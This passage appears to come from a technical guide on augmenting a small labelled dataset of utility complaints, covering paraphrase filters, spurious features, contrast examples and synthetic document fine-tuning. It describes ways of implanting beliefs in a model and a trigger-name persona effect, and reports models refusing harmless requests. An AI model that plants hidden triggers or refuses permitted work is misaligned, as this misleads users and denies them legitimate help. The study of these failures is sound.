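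Large early gains can also come from something other than information about the task. Zhao and colleagues replaced the labels of their generated examples with random ones, and fine-tuning still raised average accuracy from 33.2% to 42.0%. The gain with the original labels was 14.5 points, so 8.8 of those points didn't depend on correct labels. The prompted model had failed to give a valid label 45% of the time, and training fixed this even with random labels. Current models rarely give invalid labels, so their gain would probably be much smaller.

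Something similar may have happened in Lee and colleagues' test on film-review sentiment, where 40 seeds gave 82.8% and 14 additional examples raised this to 94.0%. Fourteen texts probably taught the 7-billion-parameter model little about sentiment, but helped it express a distinction it could already make. Anyone who reports a gain from rewrites should therefore repeat the training with shuffled labels, and train the seeds-only copy for as many steps as the copy trained on rewrites.

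### Label drift, repetition and loss of variety

A generator asked for variety changes details, and one of those details may be the reason for the label. If "right next to the fuse box" becomes "in the hallway", an urgent complaint may well become routine. A lively rewrite of "the tap in the bathroom drips" may add a neighbour's flooded ceiling, which makes a routine complaint urgent. Both rewrites keep their seed's label, which is now wrong.

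Rewriting a rewrite makes drift worse. If each step preserves the label 95% of the time, about 77% of labels are still right after five steps (0.95⁵). Lee and colleagues avoided this by working only from the original seeds. When they also let GPT-3.5 work from its own earlier examples, accuracy fell.

Repetitive rewrites waste training but don't necessarily cause errors. If 30 of 240 rewrites differ only in which room the water enters, the model trains on nearly the same example 30 times. The rewrites as a group can also be less varied than real complaints, or varied in the wrong way. In *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, Inoshita (2026) compared the lengths of generated and real texts on seven datasets. Given a class name but no example, Llama 3.1 8B wrote texts that were on average about two to four times as long as real ones. When it paraphrased texts, short ones got longer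 and long ones got shorter. A model trained on such data learns from complaints that don't look like the ones it will later classify.

Counting different texts doesn't reveal this problem. In Inoshita's comparison, the accuracy of the resulting classifier was almost unrelated to the share of unique texts in the generated set (a correlation of −0.17) but moderately correlated with the breadth of the set's vocabulary (+0.51). As a simple check that needs no labels, the utility can compare the average length and the number of different words in 240 rewrites with those in 240 real complaints.

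### Filters

An agreement filter runs a classifier on every rewrite and drops those whose predicted label differs from the seed's. LAMBADA used a classifier trained on the seeds. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, the generator judges its own texts against the task description, and people check some of them.

A filter is less effective if it makes the same mistakes as the generator. Suppose 36 of the 240 rewrites, or 15%, no longer fit their labels. A filter that catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones leaves about 191 texts, of which 7, or 4%, are wrong. If the same model both writes and judges, it may catch only 30%, since it may misapply the label in the same way both times. Then 25 of the remaining 209 or so texts, or 12%, are wrong. A strict confidence threshold, such as keeping only rewrites to which the filter gives a probability above 0.9, also removes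 the borderline complaints that would have changed the trained model most.

For repetition, one can compare the words of each pair of texts. The Jaccard similarity of two sets of words *A* and *B* is

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both. The fuse box seed and its paraphrase in the first table share 7 of 17 words, so J = 0.41. Lago and colleagues remove texts above 0.4, using a fast approximation called MinHash, both when they resemble another generated text and when they resemble a real one. If one counts single words, that threshold would reject even this ordinary paraphrase. It makes sense for new examples, but someone who wants paraphrases needs a higher one. Ziegler and colleagues used a different measure of overlap and removed texts only above 0.85. Neither method notices two complaints that describe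 the same event in different words, for which one has to compare embeddings.

Embeddings can also show whether a rewrite has strayed from its class. A distance filter embeds the real examples and the candidates, measures how far each candidate lies from the nearest real example of its class, and keeps the closest. Most embedding models scale their vectors *u* and *v* to length one, in which case

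‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2(1 − cos(*u*, *v*)).

A cosine similarity of 0.8 then always means a distance of 0.63, so it is pointless to filter by both.

Distance does not reliably detect some kinds of drift. The problem in "Water came through the ceiling by the fuse box last week, but the plumber has fixed it" is no longer urgent, yet the text probably lies very close to the urgent seed because it is about the same thing. A good new complaint about a smell of gas may be far from all 12 urgent seeds if none of them mentions gas. The filter would keep the first text and drop the second. It mainly removes texts on the wrong subject, which matters more for sorting news by topic than for telling urgent leaks from routine ones.

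*Fence* (2026), a method for training small models that screen the inputs of language-model applications, tests realism more directly. One model generates texts and another tries to tell them from real ones. The utility could do a rough version by hand, mixing 20 rewrites with 20 unlabelled real complaints and asking a colleague to pick out the rewrites. If the colleague gets nearly all of them right, the utility could ask how they recognised them.

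### A test of distance filtering

In August 2026, Schindler and Ruz tested a distance filter at a scale close to the utility's (*Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*). They drew 10, 25 or 50 real texts per class from each of seven datasets. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash real examples and had it generate three candidates for every text they needed. They kept the candidates closest to real examples and trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of the real texts and kept candidates together, giving the closest candidates the most weight.

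Their baseline was SMOTE, an older method that produces no text at all. It takes the embeddings *x* and *x′* of two real examples from the same class and adds a point between them,

*x*ₙₑᵥ = *x* + λ(*x′* − *x*), with λ between 0 and 1.

They scored classifiers by macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given a label for which that label is correct) and recall. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

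| Real texts per class | Gain over SMOTE, in points of macro F1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.89 |
| 25 | 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.76 |

With 10 texts per class, macro F1 rose from 67.2% to 72.1%. Classes that were hard to begin with gained the most. In an emotion dataset, F1 for "anger" rose from 27.8% to 44.6%, while "sadness" gained one point. The choice of generator made little difference, with average gains between 1.49 and 2.31 points across five models from four providers.

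Paraphrasing didn't help. Training on paraphrases from T5, an older and smaller language model, scored 0.35 points below SMOTE, and training on texts translated into Spanish and back scored 0.07 below. But SMOTE is easy to beat here, since training on the real texts alone scored 0.64 points above it. The average gain is 2.61 points over SMOTE and about 2 over the real texts alone.

It is also unclear how much the filter contributed. Schindler and Ruz report that filtered texts beat no augmentation by 1.75 points, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the generated texts. In a side experiment, the closest half of the candidates beat SMOTE by 2.74 points and the full set beat it by 2.22, so filtering added about half a point. On a different task, finding names in text, unfiltered generation gained 8.40 points and filtered generation 9.26, a difference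 that was not statistically significant. Most of the gain seems to have come from generating new examples. Stricter filtering could be harmful, since one filter that combined two criteria rejected every candidate in six of nine name-finding tests.

The method did not help when there were many classes. With 77 classes of bank query it scored 0.99 points below SMOTE, and with 150 classes it made no difference. Schindler and Ruz explain that many classes crowd together in the embedding space, so a text close to one class is close to several.

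Two features of Schindler and Ruz's design make the results less certain. They stored and reused the generator's answers, so for most of their classifiers, repeated runs gave identical results and didn't count as independent evidence. In the runs that did vary, the gain was still 1.79 points. They also used the same embedding model for filtering and classification, and a filter that keeps texts near real ones in that model's embedding space could especially help a classifier that works in the same space. They tried three other embedding models and got results that agreed 90.5% of the time, but they didn't fine-tune a language model on the filtered texts, as the utility would.

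### A test of paraphrases on uneven classes

Inoshita's benchmark, also from August 2026, compared 11 ways to enlarge a training set. The seven datasets ranged from film reviews in two balanced classes to texts labelled with 28 emotions, where the most common class was 528 times as large as the rarest. Each training set had 5,000 real texts, and each method added about 5,000 more. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Most of the language-model methods used Llama 3.1 8B.

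The reference method, EmbSMOTE, finds a point between two real examples as SMOTE does, but then uses the nearest real text of the same class, so it only adds copies of real texts, which can't drift. None of the methods based on Llama clearly beat it on the datasets with uneven classes. Llama's paraphrases were significantly better than EmbSMOTE on one of the seven datasets, significantly worse on four, and about equal on two. The 2024 method of Lee and colleagues, which had looked strong with a few dozen seeds, was equal on three and worse on four.

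Augmentation made little difference on balanced datasets. On film reviews, macro F1 was 0.874 with no augmentation, 0.872 with EmbSMOTE and 0.879 with paraphrases. It helped more when the classes were uneven. On a dataset of 13 emotions, macro F1 was 0.460 with no augmentation, 0.557 with paraphrases and 0.597 with EmbSMOTE.

The comparison with no augmentation is misleading, however. Inoshita trained every classifier for three passes through its data, and augmentation doubled the data, so DistilBERT took about 940 training steps on an enlarged set and about 470 on the original 5,000 texts. A method called AEDA, which only inserts random punctuation into real texts, also reached 0.596 on the 13 emotions. Random punctuation carries no information about emotions, so a good part of the gain probably came from longer training. Paraphrases had the same extra steps as AEDA but did worse, which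 suggests that rewording the texts did some damage. Inoshita blames texts that no longer fit their class. That is plausible, but the evidence is the position of generated texts in embedding space and the accuracy of the classifiers, and no one appears to have checked the labels.

Inoshita then varied the number of real texts on the 13-emotion dataset. CIEGAD, the most elaborate method tested, has Llama write new examples between and around clusters of real ones and then grade them.

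| Real training texts | EmbSMOTE | AEDA | CIEGAD | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.079 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.184 | 0.147 | 0.200 | 0.134 |
| 2,000 | 0.394 | 0.382 | 0.380 | 0.262 |
| 5,000 | 0.597 | 0.596 | 0.521 | 0.560 |

Paraphrasing did worse than EmbSMOTE and AEDA at every training-set size. It did better than CIEGAD at 5,000 texts and worse at 500 and 1,000, but the gaps at those two smaller sizes were less than the typical variation between runs. All the classifiers trained on 500 texts were practically useless. The comparison covers one dataset and leaves out training without augmentation, so it provides little evidence on whether paraphrasing helps when real texts are scarce.

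### Where the two studies agree

Paraphrases were disappointing in both studies, and newly written examples compared best when real texts were scarce. This fits the information argument, because a paraphrase uses almost none of the generator's knowledge, while a new example can use a good deal of it. Simple methods also did as well as elaborate ones in both studies.

They disagree about SMOTE, which was worse than no augmentation in one study and among the best methods in the other. The settings differ enough to explain this:

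| | Schindler and Ruz | Inoshita |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts | 10 to 50 per class | 5,000 in total, or 500 to 5,000 in the sweep |
| Size of classes | Equal | From nearly equal to 528 to 1 |
| Main generator | Gemini 3 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Paraphrases from | T5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Classifier | Mostly linear, on fixed embeddings | DistilBERT, fine-tuned |
| What SMOTE adds | Points between real texts | Copies of real texts |

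Extra examples of a rare class help when classes are uneven, but Schindler and Ruz used equal samples of each class. Their linear classifiers also normally train until they stop improving, so extra copies don't add training. Random copying of real texts therefore gave no benefit.

The utility has 12 seeds in each of two classes and a strong generator, which is much closer to Schindler and Ruz's setting, so it should mostly request new examples and use paraphrases sparingly. Neither study fine-tuned a large language model, though. Such a model already handles most differences in wording, so paraphrases seem even less useful for labelled training. For unlabelled documents, however, Berglund and colleagues found that paraphrases worked and exact copies did not.

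### Mixing seeds with rewrites

The seeds should stay in the training set, since they are the only texts whose labels a person has checked. Divekar and Durrett trained their classifiers on rewrites alone, and on two of their six tasks these classifiers did worse than ones trained on the seeds. They scored 78.5% compared with 82.5% for detecting politically biased news, and 83.0% compared with 83.9% for sorting news by topic.

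If the utility adds 240 rewrites to its 24 seeds, the seeds make up 9% of the data and have about that much influence on the loss. Giving each rewrite a weight of 0.1 would give the two groups equal influence. Schindler and Ruz gave every real text a weight of 1 and every generated text a weight between 0 and 1 that depended on its distance from the real ones. Weighting this way was only 0.22 points better than giving all the selected texts full weight, so the exact scheme is unlikely to matter much.

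Ten rewrites per seed may also be more than the utility needs. Lee and colleagues never added more than about two new examples per seed on their classification tasks, and got most of their largest gains with about that many. Extra rewrites are more useful as candidates to select from. The utility could generate 720 candidates, remove near-duplicates, run an agreement filter with a model other than the generator, and keep 240.

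Someone should then read all 240 complaints, which takes 40 minutes at ten seconds each. For a dataset this small, no automatic filter is as good. If a complaint has drifted into the other class, the reader should correct its label instead of deleting the text. A complaint that started as an urgent seed and became routine through one changed detail lies close to the boundary between the classes. The corrected label also comes from a person who knows the rule, so it adds information that neither the seeds nor the generator contained.

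## When the seed texts share more than their label

A model can learn the wrong rule from a dataset even when every label is right. People who fear an electrical fire often write angrily, so all 12 of the utility's urgent seeds might be angry and all 12 routine ones calm. A generator asked to write similar complaints copies their tone along with their content, producing 120 angry urgent rewrites and 120 calm routine ones. A rule that calls a complaint urgent if it is angry now fits all 240 texts as well as a rule that calls it urgent if it describes a danger. Tone is an incidental feature here, which means the seeds of one class share it but it is irrelevant to the label.

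Someone who reads the rewrites will find no wrong labels, and an agreement filter will keep every rewrite. Testing on the held-back complaints may not reveal the problem either. If 95% of urgent complaints are angry and 95% of routine ones are calm, a model that detects only anger classifies 95% of them correctly, but it labels a polite tenant's report of a gas smell as routine.

Anger has an obvious cause, but other incidental features can be split unevenly between the classes by luck. If 12 of the 24 seeds mention a family member, and such mentions are unrelated to urgency, the chance that they split 9 to 3 or more unevenly is 3.9%. It is easy to list 50 such features, and about two of them would be expected to split that unevenly. Ten rewrites per seed can turn a 9 to 3 split into 90 to 30, which would almost never happen by chance in 240 separately collected complaints.

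The model that generates the rewrites also adds patterns of its own. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), which covers ten tasks, reports that language models trained on a mix of real and generated data picked up biases from the generated data and did worse on tasks directly related to those biases.

### Ridge regression with two features

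A small linear model shows how credit gets divided between content and tone. Let content be 1 if a complaint describes a danger and 0 otherwise, and let tone be 1 if it is angry and 0 if it is calm. The model gives each complaint the score

score = *c* × content + *t* × tone,

which should be 1 for urgent complaints and 0 for routine ones. Ridge regression picks the weights *c* and *t* that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 1 and no intercept (no constant added to the score), ten angry urgent complaints and ten calm routine ones give

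10(1 − *c* − *t*)² + *c*² + *t*².

The routine complaints drop out because both their features are 0, so their score is 0 whatever the weights are. Setting the slopes with respect to *c* and *t* to zero gives

11*c* + 10*t* = 10
10*c* + 11*t* = 10,

and therefore *c* = *t* = 10/21 = 0.476. Without the penalty, any two weights that add up to 1 would fit perfectly. The penalty favours the smallest weights, which means an equal split.

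More rewrites of the same kind don't help. With 120 angry urgent complaints instead of ten, both weights are 120/241, or 0.498.

Now add ten calm urgent complaints and ten angry routine ones. These are contrast examples, which separate the incidental feature from the label. The sum to minimize becomes

10(1 − *c* − *t*)² + 10(1 − *c*)² + 10*t*² + *c*² + *t*²,

and the equations become

21*c* + 10*t* = 20
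10*c* + 21*t* = 10.

The solution is *c* = 320/341 = 0.938 and *t* = 10/341 = 0.029.

| Complaint | Score without contrast examples | Score with contrast examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and angry | 0.952 | 0.968 |
| Dangerous and calm | 0.476 | 0.938 |
| Harmless and angry | 0.476 | 0.029 |
| Harmless and calm | 0 | 0 |

Without contrast examples, the model can't distinguish a calm report of a gas leak from an angry question about a bill. The first few contrast examples help the most. One of each kind changes the weights to 0.727 for content and 0.227 for tone, and three of each change them to 0.854 and 0.104.

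The equal split in the first case depends on both features having the same size. If angry complaints had a tone value of 2, because the model represents anger more strongly than danger, a calm emergency would score 0.196 and an angry billing question 0.784. The penalty favours stronger features because they need less weight to have the same effect on the score. Adding ten contrast examples of each kind would still fix this, giving the calm emergency a score of 0.938 and the angry question 0.031.

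### How far the linear model can stand for a language model

A classifier works with log-odds, for which there is a similar formula. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, show that a model which has learned its training distribution exactly gives

label log-odds = log-odds from content alone + ln( share of urgent training texts with this tone / share of routine training texts with this tone ),

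as long as content and tone are independent within each class. If 95% of the urgent texts and 5% of the routine ones are angry, anger adds ln 19 = 2.9 to the log-odds and calm subtracts 2.9. A calm complaint whose content alone gives log-odds of +2 then ends up at −0.9, so the model calls it routine. When anger is equally common in both classes, the last term is zero.

Matton and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters for this kind of reliance. In one task, the model judged whether the solution to a maths problem was correct, and the incidental feature was the user's stated opinion of the solution. In the other, the model decided whether a biography belonged to an attorney or a paralegal, and the incidental feature was gender. They fine-tuned the models on data in which one value of the feature occurred in 95% of one class and 5% of the other, then reversed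 the correlation for testing. The table shows the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random text of one class above a random text of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the model ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

| Model | Maths solutions | Occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Fine-tuned with the 95% correlation | 0.077 | 0.378 |
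| Fine-tuned on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

The occupations are the only case here in which training created the problem. On the maths task, the models already followed the user's opinion before any fine-tuning, and balanced data largely removed that tendency. A model's reliance on an incidental feature can come from earlier training as well as from the seeds, which is a reason to test for it before fine-tuning too.

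The linear model also predicts that added examples can change what a model learns from the existing ones, and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found this in real networks. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning on archaic bird names can make a model answer unrelated questions in a 19th-century persona. In the new experiment, every request for an archaic name came from a user called Michael, so the task and the user's name always occurred together. After training on 600 such examples, Qwen3-8B used the persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got bird names that are still current raised the figure to 71.9%, but it stayed low for other users. The 600 archaic examples hadn't changed, but the added ones paired bird naming with modern language, so the model linked the persona more strongly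 to Michael's name.

The same thing happened in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The training set contained digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". At first, the network called 9.8% of other digits "7" when they had the patch. After Clarke and colleagues added correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%. Longer training can't explain the rise, because every run had the same number of steps. The amount of added data can't explain it either, because adding the same number of correctly labelled digits of other kinds instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

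For the utility, this means that contrast examples reliably reduce the weight of one feature but may shift some of that weight to features other than content. Suppose the urgent seeds are also shorter than the routine ones. The linear model then gives content, tone and brevity a weight of 0.323 each. If the contrast examples vary the tone but keep urgent complaints short and routine ones long, the weight of tone falls to 0.015, while content and brevity rise to 0.484 each.

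Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a two-feature ridge regression much like the one above, but they call it a simplified hypothesis. It leaves out the optimizer, the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes. When they trained on the bird names with plain gradient descent instead of the more common AdamW, the persona appeared about equally often for Michael (8.8%) and for other users (10.1%), although those runs may have been too short.

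The linear model also starts with ready-made numbers for content and tone, whereas a language model computes its own features, which training can change. *Facts in Stats* (2025) tested models pretrained on data with more or less variety. Retraining only the last layer on varied data did not fix a model that had seen little variety, and further training on uniform data made good features worse. Including contrast examples from the start is therefore probably safer than adding them later. The linear model is a good guide to which texts are missing from a dataset, but its weights don't predict how large the effect will be in a language model.

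### Unintended patterns in a large training set

Incidental features also occur in datasets thousands of times larger than the utility's. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied post-training, which turns a language model into an assistant. Developers combine many smaller datasets for this stage, each meant to teach one behaviour, and each of these chunks has its own quirks of wording and format.

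Murray and colleagues wrote a program called SURF to find the resulting failures. It combines short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian", and has a language model write prompts that fit them. A second model scores the answers for a chosen fault, and the next round favours the descriptions behind the worst answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 5 + 8 = 13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. GPT-5.1 replied with computer code to a few everyday sentences beginning with "if". Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words like "invoice" and "voucher". Because SURF searches for the worst cases, its results show that these faults exist but not how common they are in normal use.

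Tracing a fault to its cause requires the training data, so the researchers turned to Tülu 3, an open model whose developer, Ai2, has published all of its roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples. A second program, TURF, has a language model describe each training prompt and each response in ten short phrases. Given a faulty answer, it finds the 1,000 response descriptions closest to the fault and counts which kinds of prompt occur with them most often. TURF and simple keyword searches led to patterns like these:

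| What Tülu 3 does | Pattern in its training data |
|---|---|
| Writes code nobody requested when a prompt uses formal words | "Elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| Claims that Ai2 made other companies' models | 220 prompts teach the model about its own identity |
| Refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13 | Several examples refuse to give technical details of that phone |
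| Denies true statements about who invented something | About 250 examples reject false statements in the same format |

To test whether the pattern in the data caused the fault, Murray and colleagues also changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning. They laid out 1,500 logic questions like a data-extraction task, which Tülu 3 had learned to answer very briefly. Its answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2, which had not been trained on this data, barely changed.

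The most useful experiment for the utility concerned the inventors. The researchers varied how many training examples rejected false claims ("James Watt did not invent the airplane") and how many accepted true ones. The model denied fewer true facts when they removed the rejections or added acceptances. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so balancing the data preserved the intended behaviour. The 250 examples were not the only cause, because the model also denied fewer true facts when the researchers removed the rest of the dataset that contained the rejections, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to contradict users.

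In another test, the researchers varied how often answers to two-part maths questions ended with "I hope it is correct". In the original data, 93% of such answers did. How often the trained model used the phrase depended on the mix, and it never used the phrase when the data lacked it. This fits the log-odds formula, in which a feature's effect depends on how often it occurs with each label. Using a larger model or more training does not reliably remove such patterns. The 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 also learned the patterns the researchers checked, and later reinforcement learning weakened some and strengthened others.

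### Listing what each class shares

The utility can start by counting how often each feature appears in its urgent seeds and in its routine ones. Useful things to check are tone, length, greetings, spelling, punctuation, who is writing, the season and whether the complaint came by email or text message. It should take an uneven count seriously even if the imbalance arose by chance, because the model trains on these seeds either way.

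For each feature, the staff can ask whether they would change a complaint's label if only that feature changed. They would for a smell of gas, so the utility should leave that correlation alone, but they wouldn't for anger, which is therefore incidental. Anger might still be weak evidence of a real emergency, in which case a model that ignores it could do slightly worse on typical complaints. The utility would have to accept this if its rule is that tone doesn't count.

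A language model can help with the list. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a model reads texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that evaluates to true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A model then edits each pattern out of some texts without changing their meaning, and UNMASK measures how much the classifier's probabilities change.

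That last step matters because a classifier doesn't use every pattern in its data. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Ravuru and Srivastava found ten patterns. BERT used nine of them, and the related model RoBERTa used six. One pattern made a label's odds about ten times as high, but neither model used it. Their method only works for patterns that fit into a line of code, so it misses tone and topic. The utility would need a person or a language model to judge those, and with 24 seeds a person can do it in a few minutes.

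### Writing contrast examples

Contrast examples fill the combinations that the seeds lack. For tone, there are four:

| | Angry | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Water is pouring onto my fuse box and NOBODY picks up the phone! | Hello, some water is coming through the ceiling next to the fuse box. Thank you for looking into it. |
| Routine | This is the third time I've asked about my bill. Are you all asleep? | Could you please tell me why my bill went up in March? |

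The simplest way to get them is to have the generator rewrite an existing complaint in the opposite tone and keep every fact. Close paraphrases that only reword a complaint add little, but changing the tone separates it from the content. In the bird-name experiment, too, the added examples had the strongest effect when they used modern names for the same species as the archaic ones. Examples with other species had a weaker effect, and general instruction data had none. A calm version of the fuse box complaint should therefore be more useful than a calm complaint about something else.

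For a set of 240, the utility could aim for 60 texts in each of the four cells by replacing half of the angry urgent rewrites and half of the calm routine ones. If there are several incidental features, the utility doesn't need to fill every combination equally. It can add tone to the attributes it already assigns to each rewrite, then count again. The count will show whether the generator ignored an instruction, for instance by making every calm complaint longer.

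Changing a text's tone can also change its correct label, for instance if the calm version mentions that the leak has nearly stopped. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their edited texts, six had the wrong label, even though a second model had approved them all. At that rate, about seven of the utility's 120 contrast examples would be mislabeled until someone read and corrected them.

If the utility can't write good contrast examples, it could state the rule explicitly. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes using a written description of the task as an additional training signal when a small dataset lacks examples that separate the intended rule from a false one. The utility could also leave the trained model as it is, have it classify an angry and a calm version of every new complaint, and average the two probabilities.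 Matton and colleagues used this method to raise the AUROC on the occupations task from 0.378 to 0.945, the same as with balanced training. On the maths task they reached 0.676, compared with 0.791 for balanced training. The utility would have to pay for the edits for as long as it used the classifier.

### Testing on rewrites that change the style

Ordinary held-out complaints include too few that are urgent but calm for a useful test. If 95% of urgent complaints are angry, a sample of ten urgent ones has only about a 40% chance of including a calm one. With a large pool of real texts, researchers can search for exceptions. For example, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of restaurant reviews in which positive reviews always mention ambiance and negative ones never do, and a test set of 4,279 reviews that break this pattern.

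The utility has only 20 held-back complaints, so it should write an angry and a calm version of each and keep both out of training. For every pair it can then compute

shift = log-odds of the angry version − log-odds of the calm version,

and average the result. A model that ignores tone has an average shift near zero. By the formula above, a model that fully absorbed a 95% correlation would have a shift of about 5.9. Matton and colleagues treat an average below 0.5 as weak, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by less than 1.65. The utility should also count how many labels change within pairs, and run the whole test on the model before fine-tuning.

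One rewrite per complaint may not be enough. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about the same sum in many wordings, 20 times each. It wrongly answered no every time to "Is this true: 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Testing only one of these wordings would have made the error seem either universal or absent.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides a good example of such a test on a small dataset. The data came from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 critiques of texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI safety, with expert ratings of each critique's quality. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B with LoRA on a few hundred of these critiques to rate a critique with a single digit. They repeated this with five different splits into training and test data. The trained judge beat the original model on all five, and closed about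 half of the original model's gap to Claude Opus 4.8.

Most of the judge's improvement was on bad critiques, most of which were written by language models. In one test set, the judge originally gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the worst model-written critiques and 10% of the worst human-written ones. After training, it gave none of them a score that high. The judge might have learned to recognise bad arguments, or to give lower scores to the fluent, confident style of a language model.

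The researchers therefore tested the trained model on rewritten critiques, and it kept its advantage over the original model. On Mandarin translations it did worse than the original model in two of the five splits, perhaps because training had stopped too early. With twelve passes through the data instead of three, the ranking error on one split fell from 0.0758 to 0.0532 in English and from 0.0835 to 0.0547 in Mandarin. The original model's errors were 0.1106 in English and 0.0980 in Mandarin.

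These results make it unlikely that the judge had memorised particular wordings. But as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges, it could still rely on superficial features that survive a paraphrase, such as the order of the points or the kind of objection. Rewriting also hardly changed the original model's ratings, so whatever made that model overrate model-written critiques probably survived the rewriting too. A more specific test would be to rewrite bad human critiques in the style of a language model and bad model-written ones in the style of a person, then compare the ratings. It would also help to check whether the trained judge underrates good model-written critiques, which are the equivalent of the utility's calm emergencies.

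## Changing classifications by training on documents without labels

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated documents written as if a claim were true, and it needs no labelled complaints. Suppose the claim is that the utility treats every report of discoloured tap water as urgent. The documents contain neither the complaint "The bath looks like weak tea this morning, no rush" nor the classification prompt. But if the training works, the probability of "urgent" for that complaint might rise from 0.10 to 0.95, which moves the label log-odds from −2.2 to +2.9.

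### From a claim to a training set

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out most of the steps below, and Slocum and colleagues refined them. For the discolouration rule, they would look like this:

1. State the claim and describe its setting. The claim is one sentence. The setting is several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with a burst main that customers first noticed as brown water, crews who now visit the same day, and sampling kits in every van. These details answer questions that the claim leaves open, such as whether cloudy water counts.
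2. List the kinds of document that might mention the rule, such as a staff handbook, a local newspaper, a plumbers' forum and an annual report.
3. Turn each kind into several specific ideas, for instance a newspaper profile of a technician who spends her mornings on brown water.
4. Have the generator draft several documents for each idea, with the full description of the setting in every prompt.
5. Have a model criticise and revise each draft. It might find a handbook page on which cloudy water can wait until Monday, or a placeholder where a name should be.
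6. Filter out documents that break off in the middle, contradict the rule or reveal that a model wrote them.
7. Train on what remains, with a loss on every token.

In the last step, Slocum and colleagues also put the same short marker in front of every synthetic document, left the marker out of the loss, and mixed in one ordinary web page for each synthetic document. The marker and the web pages both make the model less likely to bring up the claim where it doesn't belong, and ordinary text can also reduce forgetting.

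It is worth generating and reading about five documents, then correcting the description, before paying for thousands. If the description leaves out a detail, such as what happens at weekends, every document will contain a different version of it.

### What the documents need

Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, which were vague, contradicted the description in places and contained obvious placeholders, and had Claude revise them for one quality at a time. The model believed the claim much more after revisions that removed contradictions or stated the claim more directly, but making the documents more realistic had far less effect.

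A correction by Wang and colleagues supports this. They first reported that the revision step greatly increased belief. Two months later they found that they had never given the description to the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent and the revisions were repairing them. Once they fixed this, revision helped only modestly. The utility should therefore make sure that the generator always gets the full description before paying for revision.

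Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, and in another version removed all signs of authority. Neither change made a difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it's unclear which of the two lowered belief.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the description. The variety of the documents hardly affected answers to direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at using the claim in tasks and reasoning about its consequences. The utility needs varied documents because it wants the model to produce a label rather than recite the rule.

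Generators repeat names and phrases here too. One synthetic corpus contained the invented name Sarah Chen 439,000 times before the people who built it noticed. They then gave the generator a list of names and phrases to avoid and put randomly chosen names in its prompts. The utility could check for the same problem by counting the most common names and opening sentences.

The documents should also treat the rule as unremarkable. Slocum and colleagues found that their documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. As a result, a trained model often named the implanted claim when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. The generator's prompt can require documents to state the rule as plainly as a handbook would.

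### How much text it takes

Researchers first enlarged small collections of text in this way to add knowledge, not to overwrite it. Yang, Band and colleagues introduced a method called EntiGraph in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). It lists the people, places and ideas in each source document and has a language model write about how they relate to one another. After further pretraining on this text, a model's accuracy on questions about the source documents rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens *n*:

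accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* ln *n*.

Each doubling adds the same number of points, so going from 10 to 20 million tokens helps only as much as going from 1 to 2 million. Like labelled rewrites, the synthetic text adds no new information about its sources, so it probably helps because it connects the same facts in many different ways, which lets the model recall them in more contexts.

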